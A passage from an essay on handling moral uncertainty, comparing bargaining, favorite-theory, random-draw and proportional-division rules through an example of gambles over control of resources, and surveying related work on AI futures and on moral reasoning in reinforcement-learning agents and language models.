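In a harder case, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility program, a contraception program or malaria nets. If she gives half her money to each of the first two, their effects cancel out, and on both theories the result is no better than if she had done nothing. Funding nets would be better than nothing on both theories. But if half the money is spent according to each theory, none goes to nets, because the fertility program does more good than nets on total utilitarianism, and the contraception program does more good than nets on anti-natalism, whatever happens to the other half.

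Kaczmarek and colleagues solve this by letting the theories trade. Their Moral Marketplace Theory develops an approach that Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Lloyd (2022), in a working paper for the Happier Lives Institute, had proposed in earlier forms. It works as follows:

1. The principal imagines an agent for each theory and gives each agent a share of her resources equal to her credence in its theory.
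2. Each agent works out how it would spend its share on its own. The combined result is the disagreement point, which is what happens if there is no deal.
3. The agents make any deal that all of them prefer to acting alone. If several deals would do, Nash's bargaining formula picks one.
4. The principal uses her resources as the agents have decided.

With deworming and soup kitchens, the agents have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her money in proportion to her credences. In the harder case, let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume these values:

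- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money between fertility and contraception is worth zero on both theories, while putting everything into nets is worth 3 on both. Nash's formula selects the deal that funds only nets.

If Jane had 60% credence in total utilitarianism and each theory's agent acted alone, the result would be worth 2 on total utilitarianism and −2 on anti-natalism. The formula would then put about 12% of her money into fertility and 88% into nets, which is worth about 3.8 on total utilitarianism and 1.4 on anti-natalism. The utilitarian agent gets more from the deal because it would do better than the anti-natalist agent if there were no deal.

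Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use Nash's formula, but they choose the disagreement point that gives good results. In the marketplace model, it follows from what each agent owns. Lloyd shows why this matters with a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations. Suppose that on the health theory, value rises with the square root of the money spent on health. On that theory, a 60% chance of getting all the money is then no better than getting 36% of it for sure. If disagreement meant drawing a theory at random to control all the money, the health agent would accept only half to avoid the risk, whereas an agent that already owns 60% can spend that much on health.

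In the running example, the satiable theory S is an extreme case of such a theory, because extra resources have no value according to S once the principal has a 5% share.

### Why larger stakes do not buy a larger share

The stakes ratio K doesn't affect how much each theory gets, because the first step uses only the principal's credences. It doesn't affect the bargaining either, because rescaling a theory doesn't change which deal Nash's formula selects. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast this with MEC, under which a donor who has almost no faith in a religion may still have to give all her money to saving souls from hell, because so much is at stake if the religion is true. If she instead divides her money without trade, she gives the religion only a tiny fraction.

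If someone moves her credence from a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times more, her resources are divided exactly as before. Lloyd accepts that this looks wrong if theories are comparable, but he argues that comparisons between theories are impossible. He even disputes the example that MacAskill and colleagues find most obvious, two utilitarian theories that differ only over whether animals count. They claim that human welfare matters equally on both. Lloyd replies that the theories also differ about humans, since only one allows treating a human badly to benefit animals. One could just as well claim that humans matter less on the theory that includes animals.

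If Lloyd is right, K has no meaning, so dividing the principal's resources by credence leaves out nothing real. If he is wrong, Baker's objection to equal variance applies here too: someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's view and Dudeism would spend half her spare money on bowling. Kaczmarek and colleagues claim only that comparisons between theories are controversial and that their model doesn't need them.

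Trade does let a theory have more influence over the decisions that matter most on that theory. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two theories receives 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later:

| | Value per unit on theory 1 | Value per unit on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D (available now) | 10 | 1 |
| E (available now and later) | 2 | 2 |
| F (available later) | 1 | 10 |

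If each agent spends its own half, the result is worth 750 on each theory. If theory 1's agent decides how to spend everything now and theory 2's agent decides later, the result is worth 1,100 on each. Like the parliament, this approach doesn't require a common scale.

However, as in the parliament, an unlikely theory can sometimes gain a lot because the likely theory has a weak bargaining position. Suppose a principal has 1% credence in a theory whose favorite project is terrible on her other theory, in which she has 99% credence. These numbers are invented:

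| Value of spending 1% of her resources on each project | Likely theory | Unlikely theory |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −50 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0.9 |

Without a deal, the agents spend 99% of the resources on X and 1% on Y, and the likely theory values this split at only 49. The likely theory's agent will give up a lot to prevent this, so under Nash's formula the agents put about 26% of the resources into Z and the rest into X. The unlikely theory gets 26 times its 1% share because of the harm its agent would otherwise do.

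### Choices that cannot be divided

Many moral choices, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two other people, involve no resources to divide. For these cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each agent's chance of making the decision equals the principal's credence in that agent's theory. The agents can make deals before the draw.

In their example, a mine is flooding with ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. The principal has enough bricks to block one shaft and save all the animals in it, but those in the other will die. If she divides the bricks between the shafts, all the animals will die. If she does nothing, six giraffes and 12 canaries will survive. She has equal credence in Singer's utilitarianism, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and in a view based on Shelly Kagan's work, on which it counts a quarter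 as much.

A lottery between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, based on the number of survivors. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8, which lead to the same result.) The agents therefore agree to do nothing, although each view ranks some other option higher.

In the trolley case, suppose the principal has 10% credence that she should push the man and 90% that she must not. The agents have no deal to make, so a random draw decides, with a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which she simply takes the option most likely to win the draw, much as Newberry and Ord do in their parliament. They leave open which version is better.

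They also answer Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection that a bargain depends on which decisions the agents consider together. They propose that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the donation at once, so her agents should bargain over both together. She can't decide now on a plan for the rest of her life, so the agents don't have to consider one. This is less arbitrary than letting her pick the agenda, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead she can plan. Two people with the same credences and opportunities might have to treat a gamble over control differently because one is better at planning.

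### Following the most credible theory

My Favorite Theory, the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, is much simpler than a marketplace. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the rule keeps an agent's choices consistent over time without comparing values across theories, whereas its main rivals either need such comparisons or lead to the moral equivalent of money pumps.

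One such rival is to choose the option most likely to be right. MacAskill and Ord show that someone following this rule could exchange A for B, B for C, and C for an option worse than A on all three of her theories, even though each exchange is right according to theories that together have about two-thirds of her credence. My Favorite Theory avoids such exchanges as long as the favorite theory itself does. But by 2022 Gustafsson had rejected My Favorite Theory, because his argument about plans that are worse on every theory applies to it as well as to equal variance.

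The rule also needs a way to count theories. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as one only if the principal is certain that they will never give her different instructions. Suppose she has 1% credence in the linear theory L and 99% in S, but isn't sure that the share she needs on S is exactly 5%. If she divides her credence in S evenly among a hundred slightly different thresholds, each version gets 0.99%. L then becomes her favorite theory, so she has to stake everything on a 20% chance of total control, although she is 99% confident that this is a serious mistake.

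MacAskill and Ord make the same objection with 98 versions of a single view. Gustafsson replies that if the versions obviously belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group them, which My Favorite Theory could use. That would help only if someone could state how to group them. Proportional division doesn't need a way to group them, because the hundred versions of S together account for 99% of the claim however she counts them.

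### Drawing one theory at random

Another simple rule is to draw a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the principal's credences, and do what it recommends. A LessWrong post, *Sortition model of moral uncertainty*, proposes this as more than a fallback for bargaining. The main argument for the rule, developed in the follow-up *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, is that it avoids fanaticism. If the principal has 1% credence in a theory that promises infinite happiness, she still has only a 1% chance of following it. The rule also gives an answer when she has some credence in nihilism, which, according to the post, would leave expected choiceworthiness undefined.

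A commenter on the original post objects that drawing at random makes the principal less likely to follow the right theory. If 40% of the balls in a jar are red and the other four colors are rarer, someone who always guesses red will be right 40% of the time, but someone who guesses each color in proportion to its frequency will be right only 26% of the time with the commenter's numbers. Similarly, a principal with 99% credence in S has a 99% chance of following the true theory if she always follows S, but only a 98.02% chance if she draws at random in proportion to her credences.

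This objection would be decisive if all mistakes were equally bad, but in that case My Favorite Theory would be the right rule. A more serious problem is that a random draw always selects some theory's first choice, so under it, as under My Favorite Theory, Susan, the doctor, would never split the drug between her two patients.

Drawing theories at random approaches proportional division when each draw controls only a small part of the resource. Lloyd points out that if the principal draws a theory separately for each unit of a resource, each theory's share gets closer to her credence in it as the units get smaller.

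### One hundredth of the claim

In the running example, each 1% of all resources that the principal stakes gives her a 2% chance of getting everything, whether she stakes her whole 10% or half of it. Suppose she can stake any amount at this rate.

At 1% credence in L, L's agent owns one hundredth of the principal's claim, or 0.1% of all resources, and stakes all of it. S's agent keeps the other 9.9%. The principal therefore has a 0.2% chance of total control and otherwise keeps 9.9%. If she instead draws a theory at random, she has a 1% chance of staking her whole claim, which also gives her a 0.2% chance of total control but adds a 0.8% chance of losing everything.

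| Rule at 1% credence in L | Chance of everything | Chance of nothing | Expected share | Expected value on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory (S counted as one theory, and she keeps her share) | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| Random draw (S's agent would keep the share) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.992 |
| Proportional division, no trade | 0.2% | 0 | 10.08% | 1 |
| Proportional division, unused resources passed to L | 10% | 0 | 14.5% | 1 |

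On L, only the expected share matters, so division and the draw are almost equally good. The draw is slightly better because the 9.9% she holds back under division adds nothing if she wins everything. If L's agent staked 1.25% of the claim instead of 1%, division would be at least as good on L and still better on S.

Without trade, the odds hardly affect how much she risks. L's agent stakes its whole share whenever the full gamble has more than about an 11.1% chance of winning everything, and it can't stake more than its share even if the chance is 99%.

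The random draw is more dangerous if she receives many such offers. If she draws again for each one, there is a 63% chance that she will draw L at least once in a hundred offers, and drawing L once is enough for her to stake everything. Division has a milder version of this problem. If she gave L's agent a hundredth of whatever remained before each new offer, and the agent lost every time, she would have less than half of all resources after 69 losses. Treating the shares as property prevents this, because L's agent has nothing left to stake once it has lost its share. The principal therefore has to remember which agent owns what, instead of dividing her resources again at every decision.

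Division protects S completely until her credence in L reaches 50%. At that point each theory's agent owns 5% of all resources, and she stakes half her claim. At 90% credence in L, its agent stakes 9%. She then has an 18% chance of getting everything and an 82% chance of being left with 1%, so the expected value on S is about 0.34.

At 1% credence, by contrast, S's agent owns 9.9% of all resources, and the 4.9% above its threshold adds no value according to S. If L's agent could stake that surplus too, the principal's chance of total control would rise from 0.2% to 10%, with no loss according to S. The combined stake would be the half stake that the parliament reached.

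But S's agent has no reason to hand over the surplus, since it already has everything it wants. L's agent could offer to give way in another decision that matters more according to S. Without such an offer, it isn't clear that the marketplace model requires the transfer. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case in which George can buy his dream car or donate the money to buy malaria nets. He has most of his credence in commonsense morality, which makes donating optional, and some in Singer's view, which requires it. They allow him to donate either everything or only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view, because the commonsense agent is indifferent about the rest. They count this as an advantage over MEC, under which even a slight credence in Singer's view seems to require him to give everything.

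MacAskill and Ord deny that MEC is so demanding, because George should also give some credence to having a reason to spend the money on himself. By their rough figures, he should donate if his credence in Singer's view is at least 10%, and it might be appropriate to keep the money if that credence is below 1%.

If indifference leaves the commonsense agent free to buy the car, it also leaves S's agent free to let 4.9% of all resources sit idle. If the model instead requires agents to make any transfer they are indifferent to, the principal recovers the idle resources, but George has to give up the car. One way to treat the cases differently is to deny that the commonsense agent is indifferent, since George's wish for the car is some reason to buy it, while S gives no reason to keep the surplus.

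## Where has the problem come up in work on AI?

Swamping has come up in two separate areas of AI research. Some researchers ask what people should do with the vast resources that advanced AI might make available. Others design software agents that must act when moral theories disagree.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that if AI makes industry grow explosively, people could begin settling other star systems within years or decades. The first settlers would claim essentially all the resources anyone will ever reach. If they can keep what they find, a tiny number of people could end up controlling most of those resources. Gambles over control would then be a practical problem, although the gambles in the essay are over how well the future goes, not who controls it.

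### How much of the universe each view needs

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future", which would happen only if things went exceptionally well, a value of 1. On this scale, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future's value is therefore the chance of success at which giving it up for such a gamble would break even.

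They then classify moral views by how value grows with resources. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, which they find very implausible. They also set aside unbounded views on which value grows more slowly than resources, which they find less plausible than bounded ones. For the remaining views, they ask what it would take to achieve most of the available value.

| Kind of view | What it takes |
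|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Nearly all reachable resources, put to very nearly the best use |
| Bounded, for the universe as a whole | The same in practice |
| Low bound on the difference humanity makes, with goods and bads added up separately | Hardly any bads anywhere |
| Low bound on the difference humanity makes, with bads subtracted from goods first | Modest resources, and some bads are tolerable |

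Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society across the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. The gamble is then worth roughly 200,000 ideal Milky Ways, vastly more than the utopia. They acknowledge that preferring the gamble can seem fanatical, and that this is one motive for bounding value.

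But bounding the value of the whole universe hardly changes anything. If the universe is as big as leading theories suggest, it probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so everything humanity does would make only a tiny difference to the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so a principal who held such a view would value her share almost linearly, like someone whose utility function levels off far above anything at stake.

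The satiable theory S from the running example belongs in the last row of the table. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt such views, partly because under them a tiny change can transform the value of the future. If a million galaxies of good things exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad things, adding one solar system of happy people turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. The views in the third row avoid this, but under them a secure 5% share is no longer enough. A single star system's worth of suffering in an otherwise flourishing universe could remove more than half the achievable value, so how the winner of a lottery over control used the other 95% would matter a great deal.

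### Which view dominates depends on the comparison

To show how much the method of comparison matters, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views:

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

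The simplest method is to average these numbers as they stand, which makes the gap between extinction and the best future equally large on every view. Common-sense utopia then has a value of about 0.53, so she should give it up only for a chance of the best future above 53%. (The essay gives 54%.)

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method, along with others that set the scale by the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these methods, anyone who learned this would have to cut the unbounded view's weight by a factor of more than a billion, even in choices whose effects had not changed, which seems absurd. The objection is weaker in the running example, because the principal's 10% share grows along with the universe.

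They find variance normalization more plausible, and report that it gives the unbounded view more influence over gambles on a very good future. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reference set gives a weight of 1% to the best feasible future, 49% to common-sense utopia and 50% to extinction. On the unbounded view, every future except the best is worth almost nothing, so the standard deviation is only about 0.10, compared with 0.40 on the bounded views. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between extinction and the best future four times as large on the unbounded view as on the bounded views. This result depends on very good futures being rare in the reference set. In the running example, a reference set spread evenly over all shares had the opposite effect and favored S.

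Their other method compares the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound both count bad things linearly, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. The two bounded views plausibly agree about the distance from zero to the upper bound. With the numbers in the table, the gap between extinction and the best future is then 10,000 times as large on the unbounded view as on the others. The minimum chance of the best future for which she should give up common-sense utopia falls from 53% to 0.026%.

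The essay applies the methods to a choice between a safe option and an ambitious one. The averages below use the earlier table, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

| | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of eutopia | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of common-sense utopia | 90% | 0 |
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of dystopia | 0 | 10% |
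| Average value, equal gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Average value, views compared in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

With equal variance, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the options almost equal, with the safe one slightly ahead. Equalizing the gap between extinction and the best future still allows swamping, this time by the view with no lower bound, because on that view a 10% chance of dystopia outweighs everything else. Their conclusions are tentative, but they think unbounded views should usually carry more weight when all the options are better than extinction.

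### Trade between linear and satiable views

The next essay in the series, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), is about whether people with different moral views could all get most of what they want. For example, if a group that wants a common-sense utopia takes the Milky Way and a group of total utilitarians takes every other galaxy, both get close to the best future they could hope for. Groups can also trade when they want different kinds of resources, care about different places or differ in patience. The running example leaves out all of these differences.

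Forethought expects much less from trade between two linear views. Each group wants nearly all resources for one specific purpose, so sharing helps only if some "hybrid good" is valuable on both views. For example, two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

This difference affects who has a reason to avoid a fight for control. Suppose two factions each have a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise get nothing. If one is linear and the other needs only 5% of resources, they can agree on a 95–5 split. The satiable faction then gets all the value it could have, instead of half in expectation, and the linear faction gets 95% of resources instead of an expected 50%. Two linear factions that split everything evenly get only what they would expect from fighting. If fighting wastes no resources and each believes it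 has a 51% chance of winning, both prefer fighting to an even split.

People who are satiable now may not stay that way. As they get richer, they satisfy the desires that level off quickly and spend the rest on desires that don't, perhaps for more galaxies or monuments to themselves. Forethought therefore argues that the timing of a bargain matters. If Nash bargaining took place today, many people might get most of what they want from a small amount of resources. Once they were very rich, satisfying them would take much more.

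Threats could also undo the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat many animals. On views that give bads much more weight than goods, most of the future's value could be lost even if people spent only a small share of resources on carrying out threats. A moral parliament has a similar weakness, since a theory can gain influence from the harm its delegates would do without a deal. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so has some downsides, and making sure that easily satiable views get the small share of resources that would satisfy them.

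### When would seeking power be worthwhile?

Forethought comes closest to discussing gambles over control when it asks whether people should seek power for themselves. If hardly anyone else will come to share a person's values, even after reflection, the future may be good by her standards only to the extent that she controls it. Who is in charge matters much less if people, AI systems and even aliens would broadly converge on the same values.

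The essay compares the stakes with and without convergence. In its example without convergence, a person has a billionth of all power and expects the future to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if she had all power. Increasing her power a hundredfold would raise that fraction to a millionth. In the example with broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the future's potential. She would do equally well by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, and Forethought thinks that someone who devoted her life to the problem could do better. Forethought concludes that people should act much more on the assumption that there will be broad convergence, even if they are unsure of it. MacAskill adds that he would also care less about what happens on a cosmic scale if there were no convergence, which resembles Makins's idea that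 stakes depend on what a person would care about.

This is a good argument for an ordinary person, but not for the principal in the running example. If she is certain of the linear theory L and nobody converges, staking her 10% share on a 20% chance of everything raises the future's expected value by a tenth of the maximum, which is 100,000 times the gain in the essay's example. Forethought allows an exception for people who can enormously multiply their power, but someone who already has a large share doesn't need to multiply it by much.

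Convergence would still weaken her case for gambling, because other people would then use resources well by her standards. Suppose that on L they would produce a fraction c of the value she would produce with the same resources. The gap between her having nothing and having everything shrinks from K to K(1 − c). If K is 10,000 and others would do 99% as well as her, the effective ratio is 100. She would then need odds on L of 8%, rather than 0.08%, before staking everything on a 20% chance. Any damage from a struggle for power would also count for more, because less would depend on who wins.

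### Trolley problems in a grid world

The work on artificial agents below mostly concerns everyday moral dilemmas and emergencies. None of it is about lotteries over control, but some of it tests rules the principal might use.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained simple agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. MEC is easy to build into such an agent by making the reward a credence-weighted sum of the theories' values. But they doubted that utilitarianism and deontology share the common scale this requires, so they tried two rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence.

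Under Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for a whole episode and can spend it for or against actions at each step. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, not to Nash's bargaining formula. Under variance voting, the agent applies variance normalization to its estimates of each action's long-run value, and the theories have no budget to spend strategically.

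The test environments were small grids based on the trolley problem. The agent could let a runaway trolley hit several people or divert it toward someone else. In one version, the agent could also push a large man in front of the trolley.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| More people in the trolley's path | No effect; the theory with more credence wins | Utilitarianism gains influence |
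| A compromise is available | The agent almost never takes it | The agent takes it when credences are similar |
| A "doomsday" option that is worst on both theories | No effect | Can reverse the choice between the other options |

Nash voting fails the first two tests because each theory's best strategy is to use its whole vote budget on the action it ranks highest. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, it sometimes saved votes for later, and the size of the stakes began to affect its choices.

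Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting averages each theory's variance over all the situations the agent encounters, so it responds to the stakes even when there are only two actions. Narrow variance normalization turns such a choice into a vote by credence. Variance voting is therefore closer to broad variance normalization, which uses one fixed scale for many choices.

The doomsday test shows how such a scale can fail. Diverting the trolley is worth −1 on both utilitarianism and deontology. Letting it hit five people is worth −5 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology. If these are the only options and the agent normalizes over this choice alone, it diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding a doomsday option worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology raises the threshold to about 89%, although the agent would never choose doomsday. The agent could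 ignore an option that is worst on both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman say it is unclear how to extend this to more complicated cases.

They also raise the possibility that, under Nash voting, a theory could gain by steering the agent into situations where rival theories have a lot at stake and use up their votes. They did not test this, but it would be the kind of threat that worries Forethought, occurring between theories within a single agent.

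### A formal definition of fanaticism

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, instead assume that theories share a scale, and ask which rules let unlikely theories determine the choice. In their example, a firefighting robot can either save a collapsed person in the room on the right or break into the room on the left, where there is a 50% chance that four people are at home.

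| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC the robot goes right, although it has 99% credence in a theory on which it should go left.

Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories dominant if removing all the others would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, while the others alone would produce a different ranking. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions one starts with, one can add a dominant group with a total credence of at most k. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k above zero is "Pascalian". A rule isn't fanatical just because an unlikely theory can break a tie, since the definition requires dominance to be possible in every case.

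They prove that MEC is Pascalian. So is maximin, which ignores credences and picks the action whose lowest value on any theory is highest. They propose two alternatives:

- **The k-trimmed highest mean** removes the theories with the highest and lowest values for each action, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. It is fanatical only for credences above k.
- **The highest median** ranks each action by its middle value, with at most half the credence on higher values and at most half on lower ones. It is never fanatical for any k below one half.

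In the running example, with K at 1,000,000 and theories trimmed up to 10% credence, a principal with exactly 10% credence in L ignores it and has a break-even probability of 100%. If her credence is slightly higher, L counts in full and her break-even probability falls to about 10.001%. Ignoring tiny credences produces the same sudden jump, but at a much lower credence. Trimming handles finely divided theories better than ignoring tiny credences does. If she has 5% credence in L, trimming removes all of it however many versions of L she distinguishes, much like the tail discounting that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

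With only two theories, choosing the option with the highest median means choosing the best option under the theory with more than half the credence, however much is at stake under the other. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way, and they suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

### Credences that depend on the action

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) drop the assumption that an agent's credence in a theory is the same for every action it evaluates. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital during a blockade must choose whether to save a patient or a supply of insulin. The insulin could save many more people, but only if the blockade continues, and the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether it will. They propose lowering the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving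 the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

Szabo and Modgil show that when credences in the theories depend on the action, many rules, including MEC, can choose an action that is worse on every theory. Suppose action A is worth 10 on one theory and 2 on another, while B is worth 9 and 1. If the credences in the two theories are 10% and 90% given A, but 50% each given B, then A scores 2.8 and B scores 5, so MEC chooses B although A is better on both theories. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

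Using such credences in MEC also makes the verdict depend on where a theory places zero. Subtracting 20 from both values on a theory doesn't change how it ranks the actions or the difference between their values. But if A and B are worth −10 and −11 on the first theory, A scores 0.8 and B scores −5, so the verdict reverses. A principal who lowered her credence in L only for the riskier gamble would therefore need to know where zero lies on L, as well as how L's units compare with S's.

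### From grid worlds to language models

Several papers from 2025 study moral choices by language models, but they address different questions from Ecoffet and Lehman. The older results about voting rules do not depend on how capable an agent is, since a stronger model that used variance voting could still change its choice because of an irrelevant option.

*MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to follow a chosen moral framework, and reports that the models apply it to situations outside their training. This leaves open how to weigh several frameworks. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates both how models reason about moral questions and what they conclude. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) is about moral uncertainty in another sense, people's hesitation in a dilemma and models' confidence in answering one.

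*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines moral assessments from several language models, giving more weight to the models it estimates to be reliable. The scores all lie between 0 and 1, so no model can dominate the others by assigning enormous stakes, but the scale also can't represent stakes that really are enormous. The method then adjusts models that differ too much from the consensus. This treats an unusual moral view as an error, whereas a morally uncertain principal would hedge against the chance that it is right.

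*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank moral theories in order of priority, with ties allowed. Under a strict ranking, a lower theory, however high its stakes, affects the choice only when the higher ones rate the options equally. If the principal in the running example ranked S above L, she would stake half her claim, with L breaking the tie left by S. If she ranked L first, she would stake everything.

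A moral parliament could in principle consist of language models that argue for different theories. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of identical models discussing moral dilemmas became more willing to harm a minority for the sake of overall welfare than the same model was alone. The models did not represent rival theories, so this is not a direct test of a parliament. But if delegates shifted in the same way, total utilitarianism, which is linear, could gain influence through discussion even if the principal's credence in it did not increase.
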